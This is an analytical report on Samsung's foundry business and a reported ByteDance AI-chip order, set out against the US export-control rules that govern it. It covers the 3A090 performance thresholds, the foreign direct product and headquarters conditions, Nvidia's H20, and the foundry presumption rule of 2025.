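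The timing makes the stronger version doubtful. If Samsung was making the samples due in March, ByteDance's engineers had probably begun adapting the design to Samsung's process well before the steep price increases of late 2025. Memory could then have made an existing plan more attractive, or led ByteDance to enlarge it, without being the original reason for choosing Samsung. ByteDance may also have turned to Samsung simply because TSMC had no spare capacity. Wency Chen reported that the need for foundry capacity was one reason for ByteDance's later work with Qualcomm.

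Samsung was apparently trying the same approach with another customer, the American chip designer AMD. AMD (2026) announced on 18 March that it had signed a memorandum with Samsung on the supply of HBM4 and DDR5. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, discussed foundry cooperation with Samsung's chairman that month, according to DIGITIMES. In the autumn, Tom's Hardware's *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung* reported that Samsung hoped to turn the memory relationship into foundry orders. Samsung was still only hoping for those orders months after agreeing to cooperate on memory, so it does not seem to have made them a strict condition.

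Other reports suggest that Samsung's businesses do not always help each other in this way. *Samsung looks to outside suppliers as HBM boom shifts priorities* (Wang, 2026) found that individual units were increasingly pursuing their own customers and margins. A memory unit that can sell everything it makes has little reason of its own to reserve chips for the foundry's customers. According to *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies* (Shaik, 2026), Samsung reportedly agreed to let TSMC make the bottom die in custom memory for Nvidia, a part Samsung normally makes itself. Nvidia has far more bargaining power than ByteDance, so Samsung might still have insisted on a package deal with ByteDance. The case against a package deal would be much stronger if there were evidence that ByteDance obtained a large supply of Samsung memory without placing a foundry order.

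An order for SeedChip would also have been too small to rescue the foundry. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If half of them worked, 100,000 chips would take about 1,400 wafers and 350,000 would take 5,000. At an assumed price of $15,000 per wafer, Samsung would receive between $21 million and $75 million. Neither SeedChip's size nor its price is public, and a much larger die could multiply these sums. Even so, they are small compared with an estimated loss of $700 million in one quarter. Samsung would more likely have wanted the order because it could lead to larger ones and to sales of packaging and memory.

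### New customers in 2026

Samsung needed ByteDance less as the year went on. Its processes at 8 nm and below reached full capacity in the second quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Samsung Electronics Co Ltd Earnings*, and Samsung (2026) reported on 30 July that demand from American and Chinese customers was rising across all its processes. Joseph Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4 base die is the foundry weapon*, attributed the foundry's new customers to overflow from an advanced-chip market that had run out of capacity.

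A 4 nm SeedChip would compete most directly with Nvidia for Samsung's production capacity. Samsung was producing an inference processor for Nvidia, based on Groq's technology, with shipments planned for the second half of 2026. Samsung also needed the 4 nm lines for its own memory, because each HBM4 stack sits on a base die made with that process. This complicates the bargain with ByteDance, because as HBM4 sales grow, Samsung has more of this scarce memory to offer but less 4 nm capacity for a customer's processors.

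Samsung's eight-year agreement with Tesla, signed in 2025, is worth about $16.5 billion, or roughly $2 billion a year on average. Samsung plans to start making Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips in Taylor, Texas, in 2027, so they would not have taken capacity from a 2026 ByteDance order at a Korean factory. But the contract gave the foundry a large, long-term customer and made it less dependent on winning smaller ones.

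OpenAI's role is much less certain. The head of its Korean office spoke in September of joint production and research with Samsung on OpenAI's next-generation chips, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is working with OpenAI on next-generation chips* (2026). Samsung would not confirm this, and OpenAI had chosen TSMC to make its first chip. No published evidence shows that OpenAI took Samsung capacity in 2026. Lee's *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (2026) reported that Amazon and Google were only considering Samsung in early December.

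The foundry's finances also improved, but it is unclear whether it returned to profit. One analyst expected a small profit in the second quarter, but TrendForce cited a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo that the foundry was believed to still be losing money. Baburajan (2026) reports in *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* that the foundry's revenue and profitability improved again in the third quarter and that it won more 2 nm orders.

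If ByteDance brings Samsung the successor to its disappointing accelerator, negotiations will probably be harder than in February. Samsung expects the shortage of AI memory to worsen in 2027, which will give ByteDance more reason to want memory and chipmaking together. But Samsung can fill more of its advanced production lines with orders from American customers, which don't carry the legal risk of shipping AI processors to China.

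## How US export law reaches a chip made in South Korea

Before shipping SeedChip from South Korea, Samsung would have to check whether the chip is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has authority over it, and, if so, whether the sale needs a licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats these as separate questions, and companies need no licence to ship many of the goods that are subject to the EAR.

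Foreign goods can fall under the EAR because of their American content. For sales to China, the usual threshold is controlled American content worth more than 25% of the product's value. SeedChip would probably stay well below that, since Samsung would make the die and perhaps the memory. The foreign direct product rule is much harder to avoid, because it depends on the technology and equipment used to make a product and has no minimum for American content.

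### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, one of several such rules, is section 734.9(h) of the EAR. BIS introduced it in October 2022. It combines a product test with a destination test.

To meet the product test, SeedChip would have to fall under 3A090 or one of a few related entries. That depends mainly on its computing power, although US rules presume that many advanced chips shipped by a foundry are restricted. The chip would also need one of two links to American technology:

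- It is the "direct product" of certain technology or software that is subject to the EAR.
- It comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of certain US-origin technology or software, or from a plant with a "major component" that is.

American companies supply much of the software used to design advanced chips, so ByteDance and Samsung would very likely use some of it. Samsung's factories also almost certainly meet the condition about plants, so Samsung would gain little by arguing that the software's direct product is the layout and not the finished chip. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, are among the main suppliers of machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. A "major component" is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single essential machine is enough. A machine assembled outside the US, for example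 in Malaysia, also counts if it is the direct product of the listed US technology.

The destination test used to depend on the country of delivery or the buyer's headquarters, but BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 extended it to "any location worldwide". BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and withdrew most of it in November 2026. The worldwide scope of section 734.9(h) survived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If SeedChip falls under 3A090, it is therefore subject to the EAR wherever Samsung sends it.

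Under Section 734.9(h), technology for producing a restricted chip can also be subject to the EAR if a Chinese-headquartered company develops it using US-controlled software. The layout ByteDance would send Samsung at tape-out is this kind of technology. However, the specific licence requirement for sending it out of China exempts destinations in Country Group A:5, according to eCFR's *Regional stability* (text as of June 2026). South Korea is in that group, so under this provision ByteDance could send Samsung the layout without a licence.

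A chip too weak for 3A090 would fall outside section 734.9(h) but might still come under a separate rule for supercomputers, which sets no minimum performance for the individual chip. The rule applies if the seller knows that the chips will be used in a supercomputer in China. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit or 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing power within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, so 4,000 chips that each performed 50 trillion 32-bit calculations per second would reach the 32-bit threshold. SeedChip may perform far fewer 32-bit calculations, since inference mostly uses shorter numbers, but Samsung would need to know how densely ByteDance planned to install the chips.

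### The headquarters condition

ByteDance's nationality no longer affects whether SeedChip is subject to the EAR, but it does affect whether Samsung needs a licence. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under US arms embargo, which includes China.

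The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, some sellers wondered whether the requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) advises sellers to trace who ultimately owns each customer, wherever the customer operates.

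Because ByteDance is a Chinese company, a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia would need the same licence as one in China, even if a Singapore subsidiary signed the order. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, also requires a licence for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US. ByteDance's planned site in Thailand now falls under both requirements, while its data centre in Finland falls only under the first.

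Delivery outside China could even make a licence harder to get. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy for certain chips exported from the United States to China, but it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026).

The headquarters condition does not apply in the same way to each part of 3A090:

| Part of 3A090 | Delivery in China | Delivery to a ByteDance unit elsewhere |
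|---|---|---|
| a: the most powerful AI chips | Licence needed | Licence needed because of the parent's headquarters |
| b: less powerful AI chips above a lower limit | Licence needed | Licence apparently needed, under the original 2023 requirement |
| c: high-bandwidth memory | Licence needed | No headquarters condition in section 742.6 |

The entry for part b is partly an inference. The 2023 requirement covered both a and b, and BIS described moving only part a to section 742.6, so part b presumably stayed in section 744.23. For HBM, section 742.6 requires a licence only for shipments to or within Macau or a D:5 country. Samsung could therefore be free to sell separate HBM stacks to a ByteDance unit in Finland, unless another provision applies, such as the end-use restrictions in section 744.23.

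ByteDance's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but its head office is in Beijing. The May guidance uses the word "headquartered" without defining it. In the ordinary sense of the word, ByteDance is headquartered in China. If the word meant the place of incorporation, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would also be exempt because they have Cayman parents, and the requirement would miss many of the companies it was evidently meant to cover. ByteDance might have a better argument if it moved its senior management out of China, but changing its registered address would probably not help.

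### Is ByteDance on the Entity List?

The Entity List names companies and other organisations that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. ByteDance does not appear to be on it, though the evidence is indirect. The US government was willing to license H200 sales to ByteDance, and the Qualcomm deal reportedly needed only to stay within the performance limits. If ByteDance were listed, staying within those limits would not have been enough.

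That could change quickly. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved blacklisting the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. It is unclear whether ByteDance was among them.

Some Entity List listings are stricter than others. In November, BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). A listing of this kind would add fewer restrictions to a Samsung deal than it seems. If SeedChip fell under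 3A090, Samsung would need a licence anyway, and a weaker chip made in Korea might not be subject to the EAR.

A listing with "footnote 4" would be far more serious for ByteDance. It triggers another foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made with listed US technology or equipment whenever the named company is a party to the sale. This rule has no performance threshold. In October 2023, BIS applied it to the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries. Foundries then needed a licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. If ByteDance were listed this way, even a slow SeedChip would need a licence, as would the ordinary server memory that may have attracted ByteDance to Samsung.

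BIS can list a subsidiary without its parent. In November it added seven companies, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. A 2025 rule would automatically extend listings to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. If BIS listed ByteDance's parent before then, the listing would not automatically cover its subsidiaries until the suspension ended.

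### Renting computing power abroad

For years, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it needed a licence to buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The owner of a data centre might need a licence to import the processors, but customers who used them remotely were not importing anything.

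The November 2026 rule narrowed this opening. Under the new section 744.24, suppliers need a licence if they know that restricted chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. TPP, the US measure of computing power, is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The threshold is therefore equal to about 758 H200s, a small number for a company of ByteDance's size.

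Splitting the chips between several sites won't necessarily help, because BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as a unit. A data centre may also need a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers on this scale after receiving its chips. Those already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. Morrison Foerster think some of BIS's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal can be contested, so past rentals could still lead to disputes.

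The new requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, so ByteDance could presumably still rent large numbers of chips to choose videos for TikTok users. Its chatbot and video generators would not qualify on any natural reading. The exemption also does not let ByteDance buy the chips, because the headquarters condition for purchases is a separate requirement.

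Having another company buy SeedChips from Samsung, install them in Malaysia and rent them to ByteDance looks like a poor way around the rules. ByteDance would have designed the chip and arranged its production, so BIS could reasonably regard the sale as being for ByteDance, whoever paid. If the chips fell under part a or b of 3A090, a large installation would also need a licence under section 744.24. Below those limits, ByteDance would have little reason to use an intermediary.

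### South Korea's own controls

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to get permission to ship "strategic items", a list that largely follows international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods. Exporters may also need permission for unlisted goods if they know of a dangerous use, especially in weapons of mass destruction. A separate law protects "national core technologies", including some chipmaking processes, but it mainly covers transfers of know-how, not sales of finished chips. Samsung would have to classify SeedChip under Korean law, but South Korea does not appear to have an equivalent of 3A090 aimed at AI chips for China. Korean law therefore probably adds procedural steps but few limits. Stricter Korean rules would not remove the need for a US licence, because Section 742.6 exempts certain chipmaking equipment from countries with equivalent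 controls, but not finished AI chips.

### The dispute over US reach

Critics object that the United States is regulating trade between two other countries. South Korea has its own export law, and Samsung bought its American machines lawfully. The objection is stronger because the rule sets no minimum share of American equipment. One essential American testing machine can bring a chip under US authority, even if every other tool comes from Japan, the Netherlands or Korea.

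Beijing criticised the May guidance on overseas subsidiaries, though lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported fears among South Korean companies that the November rule would hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers by restricting a fast route for handling orders from chip designers in third countries.

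The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why its controls cover foreign-made chips in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Manufacturers outside the United States produce many advanced AI chips with American software and tools, and BIS argued that China could use such chips to modernise its military, design weapons and carry out mass surveillance. If US controls stopped at the border, a Chinese company could order equivalent chips from a foreign foundry that used the same American equipment. BIS also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which made it US policy to restrict goods that would significantly strengthen another country's military to the detriment of US security.

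The United States has a strong argument that its controls must cover foreign-made chips to be effective, since SeedChip would be an obvious way around a control that covered only American-made ones. Its claim that the controls are restrained is weaker, because BIS described its foreign direct product rules in 2024 as targeted at specific combinations of goods, destinations and users, and the rule for AI chips has since lost its limit on destinations. The licence requirements are still narrower than the rule, so many sales to customers in allied countries can go ahead without a licence. The legal objection is of little practical use to Samsung, because its factories will need American machines, spare parts and software long after any order from ByteDance is finished.

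## The performance limits and how they are calculated

Whether SeedChip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, which compares TPP with the size of the silicon. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a February correction that reprinted the whole entry, gives both formulas. BIS amended related rules in November 2026, but none of the four main changes that Morrison Foerster lists concerns the formulas or thresholds.

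### Total processing performance

The official formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, the basic operation of a TPU's grid, that the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets usually count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Anyone starting from a datasheet can therefore use a simpler version:

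TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800 (600 × 8), as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16). If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and if it has several processing units, their results are added. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, and their makers often advertise twice the speed for such "sparse" calculations. BIS uses the ordinary "dense" figure.

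TPP is a theoretical maximum. If ByteDance's software could use only half of a chip's arithmetic units at a time, the chip would be slow in practice, but its TPP would be the same. The accelerator that reportedly disappointed ByteDance could therefore exceed the limits.

BIS introduced TPP in October 2023. The previous measure also multiplied speed by bit length, but BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reports that companies complained the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". Basing the TPP formula on multiply-accumulate steps removed most of that ambiguity.

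### Performance density

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable die area is the total area of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the part that carries the current stands up from the silicon surface, so the part that switches it can wrap around several sides. Samsung has used non-planar transistors since its 14 nm generation, so the applicable die area would include a SeedChip processor die made on any process Samsung was likely to use.

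The memory dies in an HBM stack don't count toward the die area, because they are not logic dies. On a literal reading, HBM4's base die might count, because it is made on Samsung's 4 nm logic process. Counting it would lower the performance density of a processor packaged with HBM4, though BIS could object that the base die is part of the memory.

### The thresholds

A data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it matches any row of this table.

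| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Row b.2 has no upper limit on TPP, but a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under part a anyway. Holland & Knight (2026) list both parts among the items that need a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so sales of part b chips to ByteDance's foreign subsidiaries probably need one.

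A computer containing a 3A090 chip generally falls under a companion entry, 4A090, so putting the chips into servers first would not avoid the controls. One company asked BIS to exempt computers with a single restricted chip, but BIS refused because sellers could use the exemption to get around the controls.

The thresholds also imply a minimum size for a chip to stay outside 3A090. Each area below is a TPP divided by the lowest performance density at which 3A090 would cover a chip with that TPP.

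| TPP of a data-centre chip | Logic die area needed to stay outside 3A090 |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | No minimum |
| 1,600 | More than 500 mm² |
| 2,000 | More than 625 mm² |
| Just under 2,400 | About 750 mm² |
| 2,400 | More than 1,500 mm² |
| Just under 4,800 | About 3,000 mm² |

Standard chipmaking equipment can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so the jump at 2,400 means that a data-centre processor with a single ordinary die has to stay below that figure to avoid the entry. A designer could go higher by joining several large dies in one package, but would be paying for a lot of silicon with very little computing power.

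### Why BIS added density

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered chips that reached 4,800 on the old measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800 in China. These chips had slower connections but nearly the same computing power as its restricted chips. BIS later wrote, in the original January 2025 version of its foundry rule, that it had learned that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The October 2023 rule dropped the connection-speed test. BIS described the test as retained in one of its replies to commenters that month, but it does not appear in the February 2025 text.

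With that test gone, designers could still have easily avoided a limit on TPP alone by splitting up their chips. Suppose a processor has a TPP of 9,000 and a die of 800 square millimetres. Its designer could split it into two separate chips, each with a TPP of 4,500, below the 4,800 limit, and a customer could buy twice as many. But each chip would also have half the area, so its density would still be 11.25 (9,000 ÷ 800, or 4,500 ÷ 400), far above the 5.92 limit. The designer would have to split the processor into six chips to get each one below a TPP of 1,600, where the density limit no longer applies. The customer would then need six packages and many more connections to do the work of one chip.

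Density also makes a small chip on an advanced process harder to sell than a large one on an older process. Imagine three data-centre chips that all have a TPP of 2,000:

| Process | Die area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 700 mm² | 2.9 | Outside 3A090 |
| Newer | 400 mm² | 5.0 | Part b |
| Newest | 300 mm² | 6.7 | Part a |

The smallest chip would normally be the most attractive, since a foundry can fit more of them on a wafer and each calculation uses less electricity. Those advantages also make it practical to buy thousands of small chips instead of a few large ones, which BIS wanted to prevent. A designer can lower the density by adding memory to the die or leaving part of it unused, but has to pay for the extra silicon. The limits reduce the benefit to a foundry customer of moving from 4 nm to 2 nm.

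### No allowance for inference

The limits are the same for training and inference. The entry expressly includes tensor processors, neural processors and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), so the same limits apply to a custom TPU-style accelerator. Parts a and b exempt chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. This exemption helps makers of graphics cards and car processors, but not a company ordering chips for its own servers.

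Groq sold its first processor for inference, and the chip's small on-die memory made it poorly suited to training a large model. Its advertised speed of 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second still gives it a TPP of 6,000, well within part a.

An exemption for inference would be difficult to enforce, because training and inference rely on the same multiply-accumulate steps and a buyer can change the software after delivery. It would also conflict with BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, which is meant to limit both the training and the running of advanced models for Chinese companies because BIS believes that either could support military and intelligence work. The stronger criticism is that TPP poorly measures a chip's usefulness for inference, as Nvidia's H20 demonstrated.

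### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

296 × 8 = 2,368

At 16 bits it performs 148 trillion, which gives the same TPP. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 is outside a.1 because its TPP is below 4,800, and outside a.2 because its density is too low. It misses b.1 by 32 points of TPP and is outside b.2 because its density is below 3.2. The H20 has close to the most computing power that a single die can have without falling under the entry.

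Nvidia used the same silicon in the H20 as in its H100 but made far fewer of the computing circuits available, which left the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's 15,832. At that TPP, its large die kept it out of part b, which would have covered the chip if the die had been 740 square millimetres or less.

But the H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. For a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, the memory would limit the H20 to about 57 tokens per second for one user (4,000 ÷ 70) and the H100 to about 48. The H20, which was legal to sell, could therefore be faster than the banned H100 at generating one answer at a time. The H100 would still be much faster at training and at inference tasks that need a lot of arithmetic. The H20 also kept connections of 900 gigabytes per second, so a customer could make many of them work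 together.

### The April 2025 letters

On 15 April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to ship the H20 to China or to companies headquartered there. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use. AMD faced a similar requirement for its MI308.

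Lawyers call these "is informed" letters, because the EAR allow BIS to inform a company individually that it needs a licence. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so Nvidia's letter imposed no duty on Samsung. BIS did not add the two bandwidth measures to the processor limits in 3A090. A Samsung-made chip with the H20's exact specifications would still be outside parts a and b, leaving aside the separate rule that presumes foundry-made chips are restricted.

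BIS can send such letters to foreign companies too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that BIS had ordered TSMC by letter to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips made on 7 nm or more advanced processes. A letter to Samsung about a low-performance chip might be easier to challenge, because BIS would need some other reason, most likely the supercomputer rule, for treating the chip as subject to the EAR. Even so, Samsung would take a commercial risk by reserving production for a processor that was just under the limits but had very fast memory, because BIS could stop the shipments without first publishing a new rule.

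In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had assured it that it would grant licences for the H20. The government granted the first ones in August, alongside an arrangement to receive 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October.

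In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences case by case for exports from the United States to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H20 is far below both limits. However, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, which is awkward for the H20 because it was designed for China.

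No public notice appears to have withdrawn the original letters, so the licence requirement for the H20 may still be in force. That requirement matters much less than it did, because the same policy covers the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The policy shows that BIS now considers memory bandwidth important when judging a processor, even though it left bandwidth out of the limits that decide whether parts a and b apply.

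### The notification exception

Some chips under 3A090 can go to China without an ordinary licence. License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) covers data-centre chips in part b, and chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that are not designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes data-centre chips in part a. Nvidia's L40 performs about 362 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has a die of about 609 square millimetres. This gives it a TPP of 2,896 and a density of 4.8, which makes it a part b chip of the kind NAC was meant for.

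To use the NAC exception, the seller must notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the notification to include the chip's TPP, its density and documents showing how it is designed and marketed. The seller also needs a written purchase order, except for commercial samples. Within the 25 days, BIS either confirms that the seller can use the exception or tells it to apply for a licence.

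A foreign foundry can in principle use the NAC exception. It covers reexports, which under the EAR include shipments from one foreign country to another, and BIS's *License exceptions* gives reexporters instructions for filing. Each notification can name only one end user and cannot involve a distributor, which would suit a direct sale from Samsung to ByteDance. NAC also covers deliveries to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, so its location would not exclude a ByteDance data centre in Finland.

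The first of two obstacles for Samsung would be the foundry presumption, under which many advanced chips count as data-centre chips in part a until the foundry shows otherwise. Samsung could not use NAC for SeedChip until it overcame that presumption, even if ByteDance's own figures put the chip in part b.

The second obstacle is the size of ByteDance's data centres. NAC is generally unavailable when a sale needs a licence under part 744 of the EAR, which restricts particular users and uses. That part now includes section 744.24. Based on the section's wording, its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP seems to apply even to a data centre that ByteDance runs for itself.

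Chips in part b have a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, so between 2,500 and 7,500 of them would reach the threshold, or fewer if the site already had other restricted processors. NAC would cover only a small part of ByteDance's reported order of 100,000 or more SeedChips unless the company spread them over many sites that did not work as a unit. Chips used only to recommend TikTok videos might be treated differently because of the exemption for recommender systems.

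## The rule that presumes foundry-made chips are restricted

A company can apply the performance limits only if it knows a chip's TPP and die area. Nvidia knows both for its own products. A foundry can measure the area but may have to rely on its customer for the TPP. The layout it receives at tape-out consists of billions of geometric shapes, which make it hard to work out how many multiplications the finished chip will perform each second. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in January 2025 that contracts can also forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file.

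Separate packaging makes the problem worse. A customer can order a fairly modest die, receive it unpackaged, and pay an OSAT to join several copies into one powerful processor that the foundry may never see.

In October 2023, BIS gave foundries a warning sign known as Red Flag 19. If a product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, the foundry had to investigate further, whatever the customer claimed about the product's performance. BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the limits, and Red Flag 19 did not cover those chips.

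### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

Huawei has been under strict US export restrictions since 2020 and could not openly order AI processors from TSMC. In autumn 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC die inside, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-mining equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct business links with Huawei and sent TSMC a report on its own investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

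John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to BIS that TSMC had produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo and that Huawei had obtained millions of dies. Both figures are estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the findings of an investigation.

TSMC could not have told from the layout alone who had really developed the chip. But Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that the order should have made TSMC suspicious, because the die had tens of billions of transistors and came from a little-known company. That criticism is fair, since a design of this size is very expensive to develop and a foundry can ask how a small customer paid for it.

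The Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo, and in April 2025 two people told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) reported that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. Moolenaar still described the penalty as "potential" in August 2026, and neither side appears to have announced a settlement since.

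Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies and components from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910C. The finding does not show that Samsung broke any rule, since Huawei could have stockpiled the parts or bought them through other companies.

BIS first reacted with a letter in November 2024 that stopped TSMC from supplying certain AI chips to Chinese customers. Whether Samsung received a similar letter has not been publicly confirmed. BIS doesn't publish these letters, and companies have little reason to disclose them. A letter to TSMC alone would have left Samsung free to take on the customers TSMC had to turn away, so BIS had a reason to write to Samsung too or to issue a general rule.

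### What BIS presumes

The general rule came out on 16 January 2025, and foundries had to comply from 31 January. It covers "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", which are logic chips made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. That includes chips made on any Samsung process that would make sense for SeedChip.

When a foundry or OSAT wants to ship such a chip, BIS presumes that it falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intended it for data centres. The data-centre presumption also removes the exemption for less powerful chips made for other purposes. Samsung therefore could not clear SeedChip just by showing BIS a ByteDance datasheet with a low TPP.

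The presumption does not apply to complete computers, which have their own entries in the control list. BIS expected the presumption to matter mainly when a foundry sends chips to a designer or a packager.

The rule originally gave foundries and OSATs three ways to overcome the presumption. BIS closed two of them to Chinese designers on 19 November 2026.

| Way to overcome the presumption | For a ByteDance design in February 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
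|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer designed the chip | Closed | Closed |
| The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and Country Group D:5 and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Open | Closed |
| An approved OSAT packages the chip and confirms the same | Open | Closed |

BIS chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count because companies can check them. A foundry always knows which process it used. If it also packages the chip, it knows how many dies went into the final product without relying on the customer. BIS extended similar trust to outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) that it had vetted.

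The transistor limit stays at 30 billion for packages with HBM but rises over time for those without it. In its introduction to the rule, BIS gives the rising limit as 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later, but doesn't give a figure for 2028. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last two years, but a cautious exporter would check before relying on that.

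### Approved and authorised designers

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Tesla. Broadcom, Qualcomm and MediaTek, the three companies that news reports have linked to ByteDance's custom chips, are also on the list. Samsung and TSMC are on a separate list of 24 approved chip packagers (OSATs), so Samsung could have vouched for SeedChip's transistor count in February either as the foundry or as an approved packager.

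A committee of several US agencies decides which companies join the lists. It considers a company's compliance record, its ownership, where it operates and whether it can prevent the diversion of its chips. Applying carries little risk, because a refusal creates no new licence requirement and does not stop the company from obtaining licences or applying again.

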